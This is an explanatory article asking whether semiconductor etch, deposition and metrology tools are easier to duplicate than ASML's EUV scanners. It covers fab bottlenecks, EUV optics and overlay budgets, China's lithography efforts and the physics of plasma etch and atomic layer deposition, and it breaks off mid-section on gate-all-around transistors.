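# Are etch, deposition and metrology tools easier to duplicate than EUV scanners?

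## What do these machines do, and what counts as duplicating one?

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery that turns bare silicon discs, or wafers, into finished chips. A chip factory, or fab, holds hundreds of these machines. The best known is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, a lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm) to project a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners. Fabs also use deposition tools, which add material to the wafer, etch tools, which remove it, and metrology and inspection tools, which check the result. To forecast how many AI chips the world can make, or how much an export ban will hurt, we need to know whether these other tools are easier to duplicate than EUV scanners.

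The question matters because a fab cannot use one kind of tool in place of another. Suppose it has N tools of one type, each tool processes r wafers a week, and every wafer must pass through that type k times. Those tools can then support N × r / k finished wafers a week, and the smallest such figure across all tool types caps the fab's output. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that an EUV scanner processes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, and that an advanced wafer needs some 20 EUV exposures. At those rates, one scanner supports around 570 finished wafers a week, however many etchers the fab has.

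Losing an upstream input altogether is a bigger danger than paying more for it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is, and argued that a more expensive upstream input barely changes the cost of the final product because it makes up so little of that cost. Meanwhile, chipmakers are buying every kind of tool at once. Chen (2026), in *KLA*, reported that executives at KLA, the American inspection and metrology company, expect global spending on wafer fab equipment to pass $200 billion in 2027.

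### One layer through the fab

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and the fab builds most of them with much the same loop of steps.

The loop starts with a clean wafer. A deposition tool coats it with a thin film, which may insulate or conduct. The method depends on the material. Electrochemical deposition plates copper wiring onto the wafer. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react to leave a solid film, and in physical vapour deposition (PVD), atoms come off a solid target and settle on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition (ALD), the most exact of these methods, grows the film in repeated self-limiting cycles that each add at most about one atomic layer. For advanced chips, the fab also deposits underlayers and a hard mask, a tough film that gives closer control over the later etch, as SemiAnalysis explains.

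Next comes the resist, a liquid whose chemistry changes under light. A machine known as a track puts it on the wafer and spins the wafer very fast to spread it. The wafer then goes into the scanner for exposure. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, chipmakers use EUV scanners for the critical layers with the smallest features and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for the rest. Back in the track, a developer liquid washes away the exposed resist and leaves a stencil. (With the less common negative resist, the unexposed part washes away.)

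The etch tool then removes the film wherever the resist stencil leaves it bare. Applied Materials' product page *Atomic-Scale Precision* distinguishes dry etching, in which a plasma (an electrically charged gas) cuts the circuit features, from wet etching, which uses chemical baths mainly for cleaning. Engineers also distinguish conductor etch from dielectric etch, according to the kind of film they are removing. On some layers, the fab then fires ions into the silicon to tune how well it conducts. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, places this step just before the removal of the leftover resist. The fab then cleans the wafer again.

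Chipmakers use metrology and inspection, together called process control, between these steps as well as after them. Metrology measures things such as the width of a line, the thickness of a film, and the alignment of one layer with the layer below. Inspection looks for defects, such as stray particles or broken lines. Their purpose, according to KLA's *Annual report* (2026), is to help chipmakers "achieve target yield", where yield is the share of chips that work. The timing of a check matters because engineers can strip a misprinted resist and print it again just after developing, but not after the etch.

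Then the loop begins again. Patel counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer, about 20 of them EUV, with dozens of deposition, etch and cleaning steps between one EUV layer and the next. Successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres. ASML puts the total for the whole route at hundreds of steps on one page, while Li, writing for the same company, puts it at thousands. They probably differ in what they count as a step.

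The five leading companies are ASML, the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron, according to TechInsights' market summary *Solid CSUB Rebound* (2025). TrendForce's *Japanese Equipment Giant TEL Emerges as Major Winner as EUV Orders Surge* (2024) describes Tokyo Electron as the only firm with machines for four consecutive steps (deposition, coating and developing, etching, and cleaning). Fewer companies compete in any single type of tool. The percentages in the table are market shares from about 2021, taken from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*.

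| Tool | Job in the loop | Leading makers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Print the finest patterns | ASML (sole maker) |
| Track for DUV and EUV resist | Coat and develop | Tokyo Electron and Screen, 96% |
| Plasma CVD | Deposit films from gases | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 91% |
| PVD | Deposit films from a solid target | Applied Materials and KLA, 92% |
| Conductor etch | Carve conducting films | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 84%; Hitachi and Tokyo Electron, 16% |
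| Dielectric etch | Carve insulating films | Tokyo Electron, 60%; Lam Research, 36% |
| Wet etch and clean | Strip and wash | Screen and Tokyo Electron, 72%; Lam Research, 16% |
| Metrology and inspection | Measure and find defects | KLA |

Three Chinese companies now compete in some of these categories. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, identifies AMEC and Naura as the main Chinese makers of dry etch tools. It names the same two companies for deposition, along with Piotech, which is strongest in CVD.

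### Expansion, imitation and the leading edge

Duplicating a machine can mean expansion or imitation. In expansion, a company that already makes the tool builds more of them. It has a design that its customers have approved, but it needs more floor space, trained staff and parts. Patel's forecast that ASML will go from about 70 EUV scanners a year to a little over 100 by 2030 is about expansion. In imitation, a new company builds a tool that does the same job, and it must first find a working design.

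Which kind of duplication matters depends on who needs the tools. If AI companies want more chips than the world's fabs can make, and trade is open, existing toolmakers can meet the need by expanding production. But that doesn't help a country whose fabs are cut off by export controls. A Chinese fab barred from buying from Lam Research, for example, gains nothing when Lam doubles its output.

A copied tool also has to meet a performance standard, and that standard varies. A tool may work in a laboratory long before a factory can rely on it. Patel recalls that ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s, then spent another five to seven years in what he calls "production hell" before the scanners reached mass production. He expects China to have working EUV tools by 2030, but not the ability to make many of them. Once a tool is reliable, it must pass qualification, the tests a fab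 uses to approve a tool for one production step. The tool that passes becomes the tool of record for that step, and the fab buys it in quantity. The standard is highest at the leading edge, the most advanced processes in volume production, which for logic chips in 2026 are the 3 nm and 2 nm classes. Because fabs approve tools one step at a time, a toolmaker can supply a leading-edge fab without being approved for its most demanding steps.

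How hard a plasma etcher is to duplicate depends on who is trying. Lam Research sells a conductor etcher named Akara. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research unveils 'most advanced' Conductor Etch Technology*, leading chipmakers have made it their tool of record for several steps in advanced memory and in gate-all-around logic, the newest transistor design. The article also reports repeat orders and a fast-growing number of machines in use. This is Lam's own description, but it suggests that Lam can build more Akaras without much difficulty. The Chinese company AMEC has been only partly successful in making comparable machines. It makes etchers for the 7 nm and 5 nm processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, but according to Lin, TSMC does not use them for the finest features, such as complex transistor structures. Lin's data are about five years old and AMEC has grown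 since, so this may have changed. On that evidence, a Lam customer could easily get another etcher of the same kind, but anyone in China would have struggled to make one good enough for the transistor itself.

### Two opposing cases

People who think the other tools are easier to duplicate can point first to the number of firms that already make them. Nobody has matched ASML in EUV, but in etch and deposition two or more established companies have usually arrived at working designs for the same job, so a second company can succeed. The work can also be divided, because a typical process tool is a cluster tool, with several sealed treatment chambers around a shared wafer-handling robot, and an engineer can work on one chamber at a time. China provides something close to a natural experiment, since export controls and state money gave Chinese firms a reason to attempt every kind of tool at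 once. The localisation rate, meaning the share of equipment in Chinese fabs that comes from Chinese makers, rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025, according to Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*. Yole reports gains in etch, deposition and wafer polishing, and calls lithography a long-term challenge. Invest in China's *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* reports that domestic suppliers cover almost every stage of production, and quotes Roger Sheng of the research firm Gartner, who sees the technological gap with the industry's leaders narrowing continuously. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, describes these firms raising funds and making acquisitions, helped by AI and memory demand. If the same pressure and the same backers produced competitive etchers but no competitive scanner, the simplest explanation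 is that the scanner is harder to duplicate.

People on the other side of the argument agree that an etcher is simpler than a scanner, but they don't think this settles much. A chipmaker pays for a result on the wafer, and that result depends on the recipe, which is the full set of gases, pressures, powers, temperatures and timings for one step. In its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), Lam Research warns that at the dimensions involved even slight imperfections can cause a chip to fail. The company attributes its advantage partly to what it learns from the machines it has already installed and to working closely with its customers. A newcomer has few machines installed, so it learns slowly. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* identifies the lack of a deep feedback loop with fabs as the critical barrier to qualification at advanced nodes. In Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears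 of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025), Tokyo Electron's chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, said that his company's lead was set to widen, in part because it works so closely with contract chipmakers.

On this view, counting suppliers is also misleading, because it groups together machines that cannot replace each other. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all sellers. Akimitsu gives leading-edge lithography the maximum of 10,000. Dielectric etch scores about 4,900 using the shares in the table, roughly half as much, but American antitrust agencies consider anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. China's gains also look less impressive when broken down by tool type. CSET found that Chinese firms held under 1% of the ALD market in 2024, though it cautioned that revenue shares do not measure specific technical capabilities.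 Yole Group lists metrology and inspection, ion implantation and resist processing among the areas where Chinese suppliers lag. A country that wants its own leading-edge fab needs all of these tools, and duplicating the whole set could take longer than duplicating an EUV scanner, even though each tool may be easier to imitate.

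## What makes an EUV scanner hard to copy?

Both sides accept that a scanner is harder to build than an etcher. Part of the reason is that air, glass and almost everything else absorb EUV light, so ASML and its partners had to develop a new light source, new optics and a machine that works in a vacuum. The scanner also has to align each pattern to within a nanometre or two of the one below it while the wafer is moving. Makers of DUV scanners face a similar alignment problem, which helps explain why China has found even these older machines hard to build.

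### From tin droplet to wafer

An EUV scanner makes its light from molten tin. A nozzle fires at least 50,000 droplets a second through a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits each droplet twice in flight. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, the first, weaker pulse flattens the droplet into a pancake, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The plasma reaches about 220,000°C, according to *The light behind the digital age* by ZEISS, the German company that makes the scanner's optics. Another German company, TRUMPF, makes the laser, which it describes as a carbon dioxide laser with five amplifier stages. Laser World of Photonics, a trade fair, puts its power at 30 kilowatts.

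A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light. It sits close to the exploding tin, and any tin that lands on it blocks light. Tin splatter was one of the reasons EUV took years to be ready for series production, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. The flattening pulse reduces the splatter, and the source uses a flow of hydrogen to keep tin particles off the laser optics, according to TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*.

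No lens can focus EUV, so the scanner uses mirrors throughout. ZEISS coats them with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that the reflected waves reinforce one another. The finished mirror reflects up to 70% of the light. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the surface must also be smooth to within tens of picometres (thousandths of a nanometre), which is less than the thickness of an atom. ZEISS calculates that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be 0.1 millimetres high. ASML makes the same comparison but gives 1 millimetre, which is harder to reconcile with its own picometre figure.

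Even with mirrors this good, very little light reaches the wafer. An engineer quoted in the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering counts six mirrors in an EUV scanner. If each reflects 70%, together they pass on 0.7⁶, or about 12%, of the light. More is lost at mirrors upstream and at the mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern, which is also a mirror. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) gives ASML's estimate of the total loss. To expose 100 wafers an hour, the source had to supply more than 200 watts for about 0.55 watts, or less than 0.3%, to reach the wafer. If an imitator's six mirrors each reflected 65% instead of 70%, they would pass on only 7.5% of the light, and the source would need to be over 50% more powerful to make up the difference.

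The vacuum is also a problem because many materials give off gas in it. In *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML (Hofman, 2022), Jos Benschop, who started the company's EUV programme, recalls that the gas restricted which materials the engineers could use and how they could handle and clean them.

The mask and the wafer each ride on a moving stage. The scanner lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time, so the mask sweeps through the light in one direction while the wafer moves in the other. The machine does this nearly 100 times per wafer, once for each copy of the pattern. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of 5 g or more for the wafer and 15 g for the mask. Sensors accurate to about 60 picometres measure the wafer's position some 20,000 times a second. (These figures are for ASML's scanners in general, including DUV.) The timing of the stages must also be precise.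 *The Waferstepper Challenge* (Muller, 2025) gives a speed of 250 millimetres a second for an older ASML wafer stage. At that speed, a lag of one nanosecond between mask and wafer shifts the image by a quarter of a nanometre.

The scanner lines up a new layer with the old one by finding small alignment marks on the wafer and the mask and moving the stages until the marks match, according to Semiconductor Engineering. ASML's machines have two wafer tables, so the sensors can measure one wafer while the scanner exposes another. During the exposure, the light heats the optics by thousandths of a degree, enough to distort the image, so actuators shift and tilt individual mirrors to compensate.

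### Overlay and the error budget

Overlay is the sideways error between one printed layer and the layer below. If it is too large, a wire on one layer misses its contact on the next and the chip fails. Many small faults can add to it, such as a mask pattern slightly out of place, a mirror warming up or the wafer stretching. Engineers set an error budget, which divides the total error they can tolerate among these causes.

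Independent errors rarely all point the same way, so simply adding them overstates the total. Laser Focus World's *Micrometer-scale precision*, an article about laser drilling machines, recommends adding the squares and taking the square root, which engineers call adding in quadrature:

total = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

If n parts contribute equally to the total error, each may be off by total / √n. The table shows this for ten equal parts. The 3 nm total is Patel's figure for aligning successive layers. The other two totals are ASML's targets for the NXE:3800E, an EUV scanner for 2 nm logic, from a slide deck by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*.

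| Total overlay allowed | Each of ten parts, if errors are independent | Each of ten parts, if errors all add up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm (Patel's figure) | 0.95 nm | 0.30 nm |
| 1.4 nm (on a customer's product) | 0.44 nm | 0.14 nm |
| 0.8 nm (same machine, same wafer table) | 0.25 nm | 0.08 nm |

The right-hand column matters because some errors share a cause, such as heat, and don't cancel. ASML seems to have allowed for this in the past. Muller reproduces a simplified overlay budget from 1999 with 15 nm for the mask, 60 nm for differences between machines and 5 nm for a sensor effect. The total is the plain sum, 80 nm, rather than the 62 nm that adding in quadrature would give.

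The scanner accounts for only part of the error. Maas and colleagues give a target of 0.9 nm for layers printed on two different NXE:3800E machines. If the customer's total is 1.4 nm and the errors are independent, that leaves √(1.4² − 0.9²), or about 1.1 nm, for everything else, including wafer distortion from deposition and etching.

Because the formula squares each error, the largest one has a disproportionate effect on the total. Suppose an imitator aims for a total error of 0.8 nm and gets nine of the ten parts down to 0.25 nm each, but the stage is off by 1 nm. The total is then about 1.25 nm, and making the other nine parts perfect would only reduce it to 1 nm. The only way around this is to measure the stage's error and have another part of the machine correct it.

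### Parts that correct one another

Gerard van Engelen, who led ASML's wafer stage group, explains in Control Design's *Taking Control to the Extreme* that the control system in ASML's scanners passes an error in the wafer stage on to the mask stage, which can correct it. He adds that there are "numerous interactions like that". So testing a wafer stage alone shows only part of how accurate it will be in a scanner, because its accuracy also depends on the mask stage and the software that connects them.

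The parts also disturb one another. Muller includes a 1999 diagram by Maarten Bonnema of everything that affects overlay in an ASML machine. It shows heat from a stage motor reaching the light beams that measure the stage's position, cooling water shaking the frame that holds the measuring instruments, and sound as another source of error.

For these reasons, ASML tends to improve many parts at once. Between the NXE:3600D and the NXE:3800E, it aimed to raise throughput from 160 wafers an hour to at least 220 and tighten overlay. (Both throughput figures assume a fixed exposure dose. Layers that need more light take longer, which may be why Patel's figure of 75 an hour is so much lower.) Maas and colleagues describe the changes this required. The source needed a stronger laser and more frequent droplets. The extra light heats the mirrors, so the optics needed new adjusters, and the clamp that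 holds the mask had to stay more stable as it warmed. The stages and wafer handler also had to move faster for the quicker exposure to raise throughput. ASML improves DUV scanners in a similar way. René Raaijmakers reports in Bits&Chips that it improved overlay on its NXT:2050i immersion scanner by changing the wafer handler, the stage, the wafer table, the lens, the mask clamping and the software.

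Different teams can build parts of an EUV scanner in different places. ASML divides the scanner into modules, buys several from other companies, and reuses as many as it can between its two current EUV platforms. It can do this because it knows how much error each module may contribute and how the modules affect one another. A newcomer has to learn this by building whole machines and measuring them.

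### The companies behind ASML

ASML depends on a few suppliers for the hardest parts. It chose Cymer, a San Diego company, for the light source after working with several candidates, and bought the company in 2013. Trumpf supplies the laser and Zeiss the optics. Hofman lists other critical modules that ASML gets from the United States, including the droplet generator, sensors, and the stages and handlers for the mask. ASML designs most of its control hardware and software itself, according to Control Design.

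ASML and its main suppliers work together more closely than a purchase contract would require. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* reports that Peter Leibinger of Trumpf called the three main partners a "virtually merged company", with open books and a steady exchange of staff and know-how. In 2016 ASML paid about €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss SMT, the division that makes the optics, and agreed to support its research for six years.

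An imitator has no obvious place to buy the most difficult parts, because the only companies that have made them at industrial quality already work with ASML. It would have to reproduce Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's laser, as well as ASML's skill in putting them together. A government that wants to block a copy can also do so from more than one country.

### From first images to volume production

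Researchers had EUV images decades before anyone could sell a chip made with EUV. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese company NTT, presented the first ones in 1986 to what he recalls as a highly sceptical audience. American national laboratories and chipmakers took up the idea, and ASML began its own programme in 1997. Hofman's history then gives these dates:

- **2006:** ASML ships its first prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State.
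- **2008:** The New York centre makes the first full-field test chips.
- **2010:** Samsung's research site receives the NXE:3100, a pre-production machine.
- **2013:** ASML ships the NXE:3300, its first production system.
- **2019:** The first commercial products with EUV-made chips, two Samsung phones, go on sale. (ZEISS puts the first phones in 2018.)

A scanner with a working light source is still at an early stage. It must then print chips that function, and later do so quickly, accurately and cheaply enough for a factory. ASML took about two years to get from its 2006 prototypes to its 2008 test chips, and another eleven to meet the needs of a factory.

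The light source caused much of the delay. ASML had expected the optics to be the biggest problem, but Zeiss solved that fairly quickly. The source fell so far behind ASML's promises that, as Benschop remembers it, customers "practically crucified us" at an industry conference. The team needed 250 watts, which would allow 125 wafers an hour, and reached it only after many setbacks. The source also had to run without long stops to clean off tin, or it would be of little use to a fab.

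Chipmakers also had to adapt masks, resists and chip design software to EUV, and a change to one often meant changes to the others. Benschop says this took them one or two generations of chips after the machine's launch. Few people were better placed to judge when volume production would start, yet he had once predicted 2006, which was 13 years too early.

ASML has kept improving its EUV scanners. The NXE:3100 had a planned overlay of 4 nm on a single wafer table and a planned speed of 60 wafers an hour, according to a paper abstract published by the optics society SPIE. The overlay target for the NXE:3800E is five times tighter. But a copy could be useful without matching the newest model. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists the older NXE:3400C, whose overlay between machines is 1.5 nm, as suitable for volume production at 7 nm and 5 nm.

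### China's DUV scanners

Chinese companies are still working on the previous technology, immersion lithography, which ASML developed in 2003 and which prints finer features by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. According to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the American think tank CSIS, China's best-known scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), has its largest market share in much older machines that use 365 nm light, and that share is only 4% of the world market. CSIS adds that Chinese chipmakers made their 7 nm chips on ASML's DUV machines, which they had stockpiled before export restrictions began.

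This started to change in 2026. In July, a source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion scanners, as The Straits Times reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). Aishengna has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, which began testing a DUV prototype in 2025. Aishengna reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. According to *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026), it has already delivered the first five, designed for 28 nm chips, and fabs are testing them.

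That is real progress, but the Reuters source expects further testing and considers the machine far from matching ASML's. ASML's history shows much the same difference that JP Morgan analysts point out, between building a handful of immersion scanners and building ones that can hold their yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. Chinese suppliers are also behind in the resist that immersion scanners need, with under 1% of the market, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

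Even if China solved the problem of EUV light, much of the work of building a scanner would remain. A DUV immersion scanner has no tin plasma or molybdenum mirrors and doesn't work in a vacuum, but it does need very good lenses, fast stages and tight overlay. China still took more than 20 years longer than ASML to put one into fabs.

### China's EUV prototype

TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), which draws on a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Its builders finished it in early 2025, and it can generate EUV light. It had not produced a working chip by December 2025, and James reported the same in August 2026.

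The prototype also relied on ASML. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, its builders reverse-engineered ASML's technology and used components from ASML's DUV and EUV machines. They had help from former ASML engineers, reportedly including Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources. One of Reuters' sources thought the project would have been impossible without these engineers. Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype, but a production line needs a steady supply of parts, which export controls are meant to block.

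Other Chinese groups are trying to make the parts in China. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with more than 15 watts of output in October 2026. The company says that 90% of the light source's components are Chinese and that it needs three to five years to bring it to market. ASML had 250 watts in production use in 2018, and its *Our business strategy* reports that it demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025. At 250 watts, a scanner could process 125 wafers an hour. If throughput fell in proportion to power, 15 watts would allow seven or eight. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* notes that the company does not state where it measured the output, so this estimate may be too high if light is lost after that point.

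Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is unimpressed by announcements of this kind. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes his comparison with Esol, a South Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment. Ahn says Esol could truthfully claim to have built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but this would mean little for commercial chip production.

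Forecasts of when China will have a usable EUV scanner differ widely. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within ten years. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's progress to ASML's two years before it shipped its first prototypes.

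These forecasts refer to different achievements, so they conflict less than they appear to. China could make a few working chips by 2030 and still not reach volume production until much later. If China took as long as ASML did, a prototype finished in 2025 would lead to test chips in 2027 and commercial products in 2038. China could be faster, since its engineers know that the tin source works and some of them helped to develop it. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, while China has to build up replacements for both as it learns to build the scanner.

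## How do etch and deposition tools work, and where does the difficulty lie?

The difficulty in etching lies in what the gas does to the wafer. Engineers can't watch this happen inside a feature a few nanometres wide, and they can only partly predict it. The etcher itself looks simple next to an EUV scanner. It is a vacuum chamber with gas lines, pumps, power supplies and a platform for the wafer, and it has no pattern to print.

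### How a plasma etcher works

To cut a hole in silicon dioxide, an insulator, an etcher pumps the air out of its chamber and feeds in a little gas that contains carbon and fluorine. An advanced chamber has about 20 gases available, according to Sirard's *Introduction to Plasma Etching* (2017), a lecture for Lam Research.

Radio-frequency (RF) power then turns the gas into a plasma. The alternating field drives loose electrons back and forth until they move fast enough to break up the molecules they hit. Some collisions knock an electron off a molecule and leave a positive ion. Others split the molecule into radicals, which are neutral fragments that react readily with the wafer.

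Electrons are much lighter than ions, so they escape to the wafer and the chamber walls first and leave the plasma with a positive charge. A thin layer called the sheath forms above the wafer, and the strong voltage across it pulls ions straight down. The etcher also applies RF power to the platform under the wafer. This power, called the wafer bias, makes the ions hit harder.

Radicals stick to the surface, and ions supply the energy that makes the radicals react with it. The combination matters more than either part. This insight goes back to Coburn and Winters, who fired separate beams at silicon in the late 1970s, according to *Future of plasma etching for microelectronics* (Oehrlein, Brandstadter and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap by researchers from toolmakers, chipmakers and universities. The silicon dioxide leaves as silicon tetrafluoride and carbon monoxide, gases that the pumps remove.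 Because the ions travel downwards, they mostly strike the floor of the hole, while a thin polymer from the carbon in the gas protects its sides.

Etchers make their plasma in two main ways. In a capacitively coupled source, the wafer lies on one of two parallel plates, and the RF voltage between the plates drives the plasma. Toolmakers often combine two frequencies, a high one to make the plasma denser and a low one to give the ions more energy. In an inductively coupled source, a coil above a quartz window drives the electrons from outside the chamber. The coil's power mostly sets the number of ions, and the bias mostly sets how hard they hit the wafer. Capacitive sources are common in dielectric etch, which needs energetic ions, and inductive sources are common in conductor etch.

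A fab judges an etch partly by its selectivity, the rate at which the etcher removes the target material divided by the rate at which it removes a material that should stay. The fab also wants the etch to be uniform across the wafer. Hwang and Kanarik (2016) report in *Evolution of across wafer uniformity control in plasma etch* that the width of a transistor gate on 14 nm chips had to vary by less than 2.4 nm in total, and differences across the wafer could account for only about 0.84 nm of that. Uniformity is hardest to control at the wafer's edge, because the electric field, temperature and gas supply all change there.

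### Deep holes in 3D NAND

Both goals get harder to meet as a hole's aspect ratio, its depth divided by its width, increases. The extreme case is 3D NAND, flash memory that stacks its cells vertically. To make it, a fab deposits hundreds of alternating layers of silicon dioxide and silicon nitride, etches billions of holes down through the stack, and then lines the holes with the films that store data.

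According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch*, the newest etchers can cut a hole 10 micrometres deep through an opening 100 nm wide, an aspect ratio of 100:1. Memory makers are already approaching 70:1. A hole 10 micrometres deep must stay within 10 nm of its intended profile.

At these depths, ions have to travel almost perfectly straight. An ion that enters a 100:1 hole at one edge will hit the opposite wall before it gets to the bottom if it is more than 0.57° off vertical. Khrabrov and Kaganovich (2026), in *Ion-neutral and neutral-neutral scattering in argon at KeV energies*, who simulated particle beams for this kind of etching, put the tolerance at roughly 0.5°. Every ion has some sideways motion, but a stronger downward pull makes it matter less:

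tan θ = √(sideways energy / downward energy)

If an ion has 0.05 electronvolts (eV) of sideways energy, it travels 1.3° off vertical when its downward energy is 100 eV, but only 0.13° off when it is 10,000 eV. Oehrlein and colleagues report that voltages in deep-hole etchers now exceed 10,000 volts, and the smaller angle helps explain why. Even at these voltages, some ions hit gas molecules on the way down and scatter.

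Electric charge also bends the ions' path. Electrons arrive from many directions and mostly land near the top of the hole, while ions get further down, so the lower part of the hole builds up a positive charge. This charge pushes later ions aside, which makes the hole twist.

Neutral radicals have no preferred direction, so they bounce from wall to wall, and most of them bounce back out of the hole. For gas this thin in a long, narrow tube, the share that gets through is about 4/3 divided by the aspect ratio. At 100:1 that is 1.3%, close to the roughly 1% given in *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials* (2026). The formula assumes that nothing sticks to the walls, so it overestimates the share that gets through when some radicals do stick. As the hole deepens, the etch slows and the mask on top has to last longer.

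If too much of the polymer that protects the walls collects at the mouth of the hole, it forms a neck. Ions glance off the neck and strike the wall below, making it bow outwards. Engineers can raise the wafer temperature to reduce the deposit, or pulse the power so that etching and protection alternate, but each change affects something else. A ring around the wafer keeps the sheath level at the edge. As the plasma wears the ring away, ions near the edge arrive at an angle and can spoil the holes.

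Memory makers can avoid some of this by building two or three shorter stacks, one on top of another. Tom's Hardware's *Chipmaking to go subzero* reports that SK hynix uses three for its 321-layer chips. But then the fab has to repeat the etch and line up each set of holes with the set below.

### What cryogenic etch changed

Toolmakers used to etch deeper holes mainly by adding power. Cryogenic etch, which chills the wafer well below 0°C, instead gets more reactive material to the bottom. On a cold surface, whole molecules stay long enough to react, so the etch depends less on short-lived radicals. Early versions ran at about −20°C and still used carbon-based gases, which clogged the holes. Tokyo Electron then developed a process that uses hydrogen fluoride at about −70°C, with a little phosphorus trifluoride to speed up the reaction. Oehrlein and colleagues report that this process cut holes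 10 micrometres deep through more than 400 layers.

Tokyo Electron's machine takes 33 minutes to etch to that depth, over three times faster than existing tools, according to Tom's Hardware. Lam Research claims its own version etches at more than double the conventional rate, in a press release reprinted by EMSNow, *Lam Research Introduces Lam Cryo™ 3.0 Cryogenic Etch Technology*. The two companies may have chosen different machines for comparison. Speed matters because a fab etching 60 wafers an hour at 33 minutes each needs 33 chambers for this step alone. At a third of the speed, it would need about 100.

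Engineers put cryogenic etch into factories before they fully understood it. Semiconductor Engineering attributes the higher etch speed partly to molecules moving faster along the walls of the hole. But Oehrlein and colleagues expect cold to slow that movement, and to help etching by keeping the molecules on the surface longer. They also note that the true temperature of the wafer surface under a plasma is hard to measure.

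Two companies, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, dominate cryogenic etching in volume production. Lam has 1,000 chambers in memory fabs and used a different chemistry in each of three generations. So a second company solved one of the hardest problems in etch, and more than one approach worked, but both companies had decades of experience with plasma etching.

### How deposition tools work

A deposition tool has to leave an even film inside narrow spaces. The main form of PVD is sputtering, in which ions from a plasma knock atoms off a solid target. The atoms fly to the wafer in roughly straight lines, so they build up an overhang around the rim of a trench and coat its walls thinly. In the roadmap, Theo Standaert and Eric Miller of IBM show copper wiring in which this uneven coating left voids. Where the first copper layer is too thin on the walls, the next step can damage the film beneath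 the copper, and the wire then wears out early.

CVD does better inside a trench because its gases can reach the walls from any direction. It still has limits, since the gases can react near the top before they get to the bottom. ALD avoids this by splitting the reaction into two halves, each of which stops by itself. To deposit silicon dioxide, the tool repeats this cycle:

1. It lets in a gas that contains silicon. The molecules attach to the surface until no free sites remain.
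2. It flushes out whatever gas is left over.
3. It lets in oxygen radicals, which react with the attached molecules. This leaves a thin layer of silicon dioxide with new sites on top.
4. It flushes the chamber again.

The number of cycles needed is the film's thickness divided by the growth per cycle, and the total time is that number multiplied by the length of a cycle. If each cycle adds 0.1 nm and takes 5 seconds (illustrative figures), a 5 nm film takes 50 cycles, or 250 seconds, and one chamber can coat about 14 wafers an hour. A 20 nm film takes nearly 17 minutes.

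At 3 seconds a cycle, the same chamber could coat 24 wafers an hour with the 5 nm film. But if the first gas doesn't have time to reach every site, the film comes out thin in the deepest places. If the flush is too short, the two gases react in the chamber instead of on the surface. Almost anyone with a vacuum chamber and the right gases can grow a good film slowly, but a commercial tool has to do it quickly on every wafer.

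### Why new transistors need both

Gate-all-around transistors require the hardest parts of both etch and deposition. Current flows through a stack of thin silicon sheets, each surrounded by the gate that switches the current. The fab starts with alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. It cuts down through them, then removes the silicon-germanium from the sides, leaving gaps between the silicon sheets.

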